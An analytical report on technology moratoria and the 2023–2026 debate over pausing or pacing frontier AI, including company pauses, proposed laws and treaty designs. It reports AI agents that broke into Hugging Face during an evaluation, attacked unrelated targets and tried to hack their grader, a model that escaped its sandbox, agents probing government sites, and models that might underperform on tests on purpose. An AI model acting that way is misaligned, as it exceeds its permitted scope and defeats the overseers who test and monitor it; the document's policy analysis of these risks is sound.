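Nearly all the proposals had a clear definition, so having one does not distinguish the moratoria that took effect from those that were abandoned. The definition matters more once officials have to apply a moratorium, as the gain-of-function cases showed. Most of the failed proposals also stated when they would end. An end condition seems to affect how a moratorium finishes more than whether it starts. The biologists named a meeting that would reconsider their pause, and the meeting did reconsider it. The nuclear powers set an end date but could not agree on the treaty that was supposed to follow. The condition for ending the moratorium on sterile seeds is so open that a government can always say the data are insufficient.

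Whether a moratorium takes effect depends less than one might expect on whether profits are still distant. The moratorium on gene drives failed even though they were years from use. Other moratoria took effect even though seed companies lost years of European sales and the nuclear powers gave up tests that their generals considered essential. Each nuclear power also gained something, however, because its rivals stopped testing too.

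The number of actors looks more promising. All four successes involved few actors, compared with two of the five failures. But suppose that the number of actors had nothing to do with the outcome. Six of the nine cases involve few actors, and the chance that all four successes would fall among those six is

6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 ≈ 0.12.

If each of five unrelated features had the same 12% chance of producing such a pattern, at least one would do so 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵). New York's pause on data-centre permits took effect even though there were many developers, and adding it to the successes raises the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance from 12% to 26%. Even these figures overstate the evidence for the pattern, because they treat the cases as a random sample. They are well-known cases from different decades, and someone else could reasonably classify several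 of them differently.

The best clue to why these moratoria took effect is who had to agree to them. Three of the four did not depend on a new law or a broad vote. The biologists and the nuclear powers could decide on their own to stop, and in Europe a minority could hold up approvals because a crop needed permission before it could be sold. Governor Hochul could also issue her order in New York alone. Most of the failed proposals needed the consent of a large group or of several institutions in turn.

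The moratorium on sterile seeds is the exception. Governments agreed to it under the same convention, with the same voting rule, where they would not adopt a moratorium on gene drives. Fewer of the governments with a veto wanted to use sterile seeds. African governments wanted gene drives for their own malaria programmes, whereas sterile seeds mainly promised revenue to seed companies, and many governments worried about farmers who save seed.

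It is almost circular to say that a moratorium succeeds when nobody with a veto strongly opposes it. The observation is useful only if one can tell in advance who has a veto and what they would lose. That was possible for gene drives because the African Union had stated its position before the 2018 vote. It would have been much harder to predict in January 1958 that Eisenhower would overrule his own defence officials.

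### Research on technological restraint

The research group AI Impacts has looked beyond formal moratoria. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others. Staff find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick promising ones and answer a standard set of questions about each. This can show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers look for examples of it.

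AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially where regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have been fined and would also have lost its standing in medicine. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse approval, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something good. Scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

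The group acknowledges that the main weakness of these cases is that it is unclear how strongly anyone was tempted to proceed. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions of dollars a year, but no single company could collect that money. If the benefits go mostly to the public, a company that holds back gives up little. The European crop halt is better evidence on this point because identifiable companies had finished products and wanted to sell them.

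A second essay, AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, argues that heavy regulation can stall one industry while the rest of society advances. Its example is the long gap in new American nuclear plants after 1978. Nuclear power also shows how restraint can reinforce itself, because building few plants gave engineers less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high cost discouraged new ones.

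Matthijs Maas, whose essay on "paths untaken" is the source for several of the cancelled weapons projects mentioned earlier, has also worked on a collection of about 160 candidate cases. By his account, many still needed analysis. He separates delays from deliberate abandonment and sorts both by cause. English investors, for instance, neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The Soviet Union cancelled an early computer network, and the United States abandoned a radio communication system that relied on half a billion copper needles in orbit.

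One objection to such a broad list is that many of the technologies were not good enough. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as plausible a cause. He acknowledges that motives are hard to establish, and that people gave up some technologies because they thought they would not work or would cost too much. Not all of the 160 cases are therefore examples of restraint, and Maas does not claim that they are.

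Newer work uses more systematic methods. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) studies why developers abandon AI systems. It searches a public repository of AI incidents for responses containing words such as "suspension", "pause" or "scrapped", then records the stage at which each project ended and why. It also surveys people who build AI systems. The survey is important because an incident repository mostly contains projects that caused public trouble and would miss systems that a company dropped quietly.

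*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from the early atomic age. These scholars find that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most still fail. Their usual example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One of the reviewed studies concludes that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The test moratorium avoided part of this problem by applying the same terms to all three powers, although each still suspected the others would benefit more.

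Researchers disagree about how much public pressure contributes. *Efficacy of AI Activism* puts the influence of protest on Europe's crop moratorium at 30–50%, higher than for several other cases it considers. These percentages are one person's judgement. A reader objected that none of the protesters had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or governments that considered the technology vital to their competitiveness.

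Scientists and journalists often cite the biologists' pause as a model. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), an editorial for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, pairs this pause organised by individual scientists with the Biological Weapons Convention, organised by governments. The convention came into effect a month after the Asilomar conference. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (October 2026) asked whether AI leaders could follow gene-editing scientists' example, and described the difficulty as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

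Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. He notes in Verfassungsblog that people have found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when it needed many years of work without a profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considered these features absent or weaker for AI in 2022. AI Impacts adds that a partial restriction may be less effective for AI than for nuclear power. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing most construction prevents most of the danger. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a restriction that stopped nearly every developer might still fail.

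## What happened to calls to pause or slow frontier AI

The biologists who called for a pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974 followed it themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a similar pause on AI. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it, and their companies did not pause. By September 2026 several of those executives also wanted slower progress. They asked for much less than the letter had, and by December their companies had done some of what they asked for.

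### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

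It was hard to tell which systems the pause would cover. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so a rival could not be sure whether its next model would be more powerful.

The companies ignored the request. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he was describing its existing schedule. No publicly available model clearly surpassed GPT-4 before the six months ended in September, so anyone who looked only at releases might have thought the companies had complied.

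The US government chose testing and reporting instead of a pause. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would run safety tests, and in October the administration ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results. President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, defends the decision not to pause in 2023. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of that period could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. In his view, studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

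That is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the letter. Companies could have written shared rules and arranged audits in 2023 without a model capable of deception. More than three years later, Amodei and over a thousand other AI company employees signed a statement saying the world still lacked the means to slow down deliberately.

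On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely and controllably. Because the prohibition would end when those conditions were met, it was a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The statement's unusually varied supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

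The companies ignored this statement too. Meta, which had named its AI division Superintelligence Labs a few months earlier, did not change its plans. Superintelligence did not yet exist, and the signatories had not said when work on an ordinary model became work on superintelligence, so a company could have endorsed the statement and continued everything it was doing. The statement also named nobody to judge whether scientists agreed or the public approved.

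### Employees ask for the means to slow down

The next call came from employees of frontier AI companies, 1,171 of whom signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI research.

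Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories wanted governments and companies to have this option, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to start pacing, so the statement required nothing of a signatory's employer at the time and was easier to sign than the 2023 letter.

That month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The employees did not mention the incident in their statement. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The leading companies believed they might be close to automating that research, and the signatories saw a real risk that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

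Some of them wanted to go further than the statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody was willing to stop alone.

The request is still pending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's head welcomes a hotline the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Both could help governments learn about dangerous developments, but neither lets them control the pace of research.

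### OpenAI's training pauses

Within weeks of the statement, in early August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that had proved much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). OpenAI thought Astra might reach the "critical" level in the company's safety rules, which would require stricter protection during development.

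On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported a wider pause after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which OpenAI was running it. According to Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a Chinese business report that draws on OpenAI's blog post, the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Some of the halted work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

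OpenAI used the pause to extend its monitoring. It wanted an alert within 30 minutes whenever the system detected suspicious activity, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways.

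OpenAI stopped training some frontier models, which no company had done in response to the 2023 letter. But its first pause lasted two weeks for most of the affected work, whereas the letter had asked for at least six months. The pause covered one company and one stage of training, and OpenAI decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

Liu reports that some readers wondered what evidence would show outsiders that the company had finished its safety work. Others suspected marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Commercial trouble makes the second suspicion plausible. OpenAI's revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, which disappointed investors, while its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. But the August pauses followed a real break-in, and a company worried about its revenue has reasons to avoid delays. The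 pauses may have had both safety and commercial motives.

### What the executives endorsed on 12 September

Early in September, Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns, drawing wide attention to warnings of AI disaster. At 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the responses that day. An hour after the essay appeared, Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns his AI business, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

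Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of development. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it increasingly helped to build its successors. In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents had also attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

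His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

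Anthropic committed to the first step that day, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he did not propose a general halt to training. He thought that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

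The other executives had endorsed slowing down in principle but had not agreed on how much or who would decide. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Altman said that progress should remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Hassabis favoured a standards body for frontier AI, which would probably need industry money. Musk suggested that rivals review each other's models for a week or two, because they had the expertise and a reason to find faults.

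Altman also told Fortune that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A company gives up a great deal by delaying a share sale, which may suggest the concern was sincere, but OpenAI's disappointing revenue was another reason to wait.

### Objections from inside and outside the industry

David Sacks, a former Trump official and technology investor, replied the same Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. For example, Anthropic might be able to afford strict testing rules that could ruin a small competitor.

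Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, thought the plan would end open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and concentrate power in Anthropic. Berkowitz quotes him in an earlier report, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The report also says that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, had called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

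Sacks's challenge is useful because a voluntary delay sets a company back without burdening its rivals. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. These actions count against the claim that the appeal was only a trick. But they do not show that the companies' proposals are disinterested, because a short delay does a company little harm compared with the advantage a favourable law might bring.

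Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory should set its own pace and that potential liability for harm already gave companies strong reasons to be careful. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement two months earlier, so there was disagreement within companies as well as between them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that market forces were sufficient and that no new laws were needed. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would buy them more slowly if they reduced their training.

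Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators but did not want "a handful of entities" to control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, also wanted to develop AI safely, but he thought Anthropic increased the risks by treating its models too much like people.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. He argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise its promises when they became inconvenient. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines.

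He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the staff around them, many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

Anthropic nonetheless went ahead with outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November METR published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A captured evaluator would have had reason to withhold that result, because it supported fears of recursive self-improvement just as Anthropic was selling shares to the public. One publication doesn't settle Karpf's objection, since a company that invites an evaluator in can also revoke its access.

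### The White House, Congress and the courts

Much of Amodei's plan depended on the US government, and President Trump's response changed repeatedly. Two days after the executives' declarations, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters, according to Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

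On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg reported the remarks in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Trump had earlier dismissed the danger and now accepted that someone should manage it, but by early December he had neither proposed nor ordered a legal limit on how fast companies could proceed.

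The executives spoke less than two months before the midterm elections, which added to the pressure on members of Congress to act. Some urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in session to respond to the threat. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing for a pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. On 23 September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

The bill would write the central idea of the October 2025 statement into law and bind companies whether or not they agreed. It is still pending and will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, in which case Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The elections may have improved the prospects for some restrictions, since Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expected the balance of power in Washington to shift and described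 growing calls for new limits. Many legislators who would not vote for a ban could still support a law on testing.

On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and quoted the companies' own leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

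This suit is also pending. If it succeeded, a judge could order a halt without waiting for Congress or for the companies to agree. The judge would first have to decide which models counted as the most advanced, the same problem that "more powerful than GPT-4" raised in 2023. The order would also apply only to the defendants. Meanwhile, company lawyers have a reason to advise executives against further public warnings, because the plaintiffs are using the earlier ones as evidence.

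### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an $81 billion offering. That day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Coxon, the former employee, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

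In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei again rejected a pause on AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In his view, AI offered great benefits and could be built safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

Amodei then outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, the government would block companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would be a moratorium on each such model until its developer made those improvements, although Amodei does not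 call it one.

The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period substantially. Amodei chose this method because a ban on all use of AI in AI research would also stop routine tasks that companies already use AI for, such as writing code to filter data. The difficulty was distinguishing those tasks from models building their successors without human involvement.

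Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, between a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei proposed for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said that the company might extend the wait over time, and that even a short one would prevent a new model from starting work on the next one immediately.

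The second measure was a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

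Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. They found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rumours had spread the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were exaggerated. Outsiders were in much the same position as in August, when they could not check OpenAI's reasons for pausing, except that Anthropic now had evaluators inside the company.

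Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This weakens the argument that shareholders will not tolerate any delay, though one day's trading is limited evidence, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Investors may also have liked the announcement because the delay was short.

### How much time the waits would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to driving towards a canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. When the details appeared, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that he should have said 85. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI beyond the company's control, and that all progress stopped during each 14-day wait. The total delay would then be

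6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months. He meant both assumptions to be generous to Anthropic.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of making researchers wait before using new AI models. They used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the best AI model they already had, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one.

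The two estimates are reasonably consistent. If there were six generations, a delay of 37 days would mean that the company lost 37/84, or about 44%, of the progress it would otherwise have made during each waiting period. Häggström had assumed that it lost all of that progress.

Neither version comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay. At the same rate, a full year would require a wait of

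365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days

after every new model. The true figure might be higher, because the shorter wait produced more delay per day than the longer one. These numbers depend on a forecast of how AI will improve AI, which nobody can yet check. But the main reason for the result is simple and does not depend on the exact figures. A rule that keeps one new model out of research leaves all the older ones at work.

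Besides causing delay, a wait would give staff and outside evaluators two weeks to study a new model before it could influence its successor. They might find a fault that the model would otherwise have passed on, though two weeks may not be enough if the fault is well hidden. The proposed agency could also raise the legal minimum far above 90 days, whereas a company waiting voluntarily can shorten the wait whenever it likes.

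Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei wants the longer wait but will not adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He belongs to a camp that wants AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which its supporters call SURA. The writer Scott Alexander argued against this position in late 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it in reply.

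Amodei answers with the idea of a "race to the top". A leading company that adopts a good practice puts pressure on its rivals to copy it, because some job candidates choose employers for their safety record. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. If Anthropic stopped altogether, it would lose much of this influence. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

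Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this effect exists but thinks the best current practice is still so inadequate that a race towards it does not justify a faster race to superintelligence. He supports much of the proposed legislation and agrees with Amodei that, after the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, a federal law should leave states free to go further. Both also think that companies should remain liable for harm they cause but that, contrary to Zuckerberg's argument, liability alone will not keep AI safe.

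### New models in the meantime

Companies continued to release more capable models while their leaders discussed slowing down. Meta, which had refused to join, introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October and described it as its most capable model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about three months after it paused internal work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that, with safeguards switched off, both this version and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

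OpenAI had paused to build better safeguards and had never promised to withhold the model for good, so the release does not prove that its pause failed. It does show how pacing differs from the pause that campaigners requested in 2023. Their letter called for training above a fixed level of capability to stop everywhere for at least six months, whereas under pacing each company trains and releases stronger models when it judges that its precautions are ready.

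The companies have partly carried out the September plan. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI has promised to admit them, which covers much of the first step at those two companies. Nobody has announced a common limit on the rate of progress, the main part of the second step. The third step has produced a hotline with China. Anthropic's own speed limit had already been weakened when the company introduced it, to 14 days instead of 60 to 90, and no other leading company has announced one. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready.

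## Which obstacles an AI pause would meet and which designs address them

While AI executives debated slowing progress, researchers wrote detailed plans for a pause or slowdown. Any such plan has to define what must stop, deal with rivals who might continue, and give outsiders a way to check compliance.

### Three designs

In September 2023, six months after the open letter that asked every laboratory to stop at once, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers stop only when a test finds something dangerous. Their plan has five steps:

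1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer secures the model, investigates the failure and adds safeguards.
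5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pause could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor whom they all hire, or a law. Alaga and Schuett found the single auditor especially promising, because every company would face the same tests and no legislature would have to act. They left open which test results should trigger a pause and which models count as similar to the one that failed. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resembled the second step of their scheme, in which a developer pauses its own work after its model fails a test, but no other company had to pause too.

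Soon after employees of AI companies called for pacing in July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary full stop, in which companies stop training new models and use all their computing power to serve customers with existing ones. A second option would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A third would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious would limit the risk that each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors.

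*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the third design, a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would remain unrestricted. The coalition would also track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence.

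The treaty would end once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition is that researchers have been solving alignment problems for years, which could take decades to meet. The drafters concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

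### What a rule should limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the main problem with pacing is that nobody knows what it means in practice. Opponents can therefore attack measures that supporters do not want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. The main candidates for a definition all leave something out:

| What the rule limits | Example | What it misses |
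|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | No training run above 10^24 operations | Better algorithms, and gains from letting a model reason for longer |
| Capabilities | A pause when a model fails a test | Dangers that nobody tests for, and models that underperform on purpose |
| AI used for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Progress by human researchers and by older models |
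| Assessed risk | Less than a 1% chance of catastrophe a month | Whatever the assessors fail to foresee |

A limit on computing power is the easiest to apply, because officials can use the number of chips and how long they will run to estimate a training run's size before it starts. The treaty's limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computing power the treaty would allow.

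But better algorithms erode such a limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could match a 10^24 model with

10^24 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 operations.

A single invention can also bring sudden gains. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2. The treaty therefore has to restrict research as well as training, though its drafters admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

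Testing a model's capabilities measures the danger more directly, but it can happen only after somebody has built the model, and anyone who steals the model can run it. Companies could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger restrictions, although the AI Futures Project expects auditors to detect this by retraining the model on the tested tasks. The testing itself may be risky. Alaga and Schuett compare some of it to gain-of-function research because the tester tries to bring out the dangerous behaviour.

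Requiring AI models to reach a minimum age before they can be used in AI research would target recursive self-improvement. The rule would slow progress most if AI is rapidly improving AI and impose little burden if it is not, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

A limit on risk comes closest to what a pause is for, and companies could satisfy it with safer methods as well as by slowing down. But the numbers can mislead. The AI Futures Project offers a limit of 1% a month per company as an illustration. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

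1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 40%.

The group presents 40% as an improvement on the 75% it assumes for full-speed development. American regulators, by comparison, allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In the summer the group called a well-run limit on risk its best guess at the ideal system, but by November one of its researchers was arguing against using it for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors under commercial pressure would therefore tend to approve dangerous models, and companies would continue with official approval. Checking each model before deployment also does nothing to prevent the theft of algorithms from a company that has not deployed anything. As a stopgap, Westover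 prefers cruder rules, such as requiring models to be at least six months old before they are used in AI research.

US policy on gain-of-function research had a similar problem because it left levels of risk undefined. A rule about a model's age or a company's computing power is less precisely targeted, but two inspectors with the same records are more likely to agree on whether a company broke it.

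### Why no company stops alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the payoff to A and then to B:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, are each deciding whether to pause, and we score the outcomes with invented numbers. If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together. Any other numbers in the same order would lead to the same result. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for the position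 of the American laboratories.

If a binding rule fines a company F for continuing, the company gets 5 − F when its rival pauses and 1 − F when its rival continues. Pausing is the better choice in both cases once F exceeds 2. If inspectors catch violations only with probability p, the expected fine pF has to exceed 2. A fine of 4 is then enough if they catch more than half of violations, and a fine of 20 is enough if they catch more than a tenth.

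Verification can help even without fines when companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and each company pauses for as long as inspectors confirm that the other has paused. Over a year, a company that complies gets 12 × 3 = 36. One that cheats gets 5 a month until inspectors notice after k months, and 1 a month from then on:

5k + (12 − k) = 12 + 4k.

A company benefits from cheating on an AI pause only if the cheating goes unnoticed for more than six months, so verification that detects it sooner can deter it. But verification cannot start a pause, because a company that expects its rival to keep developing AI still does better by doing the same.

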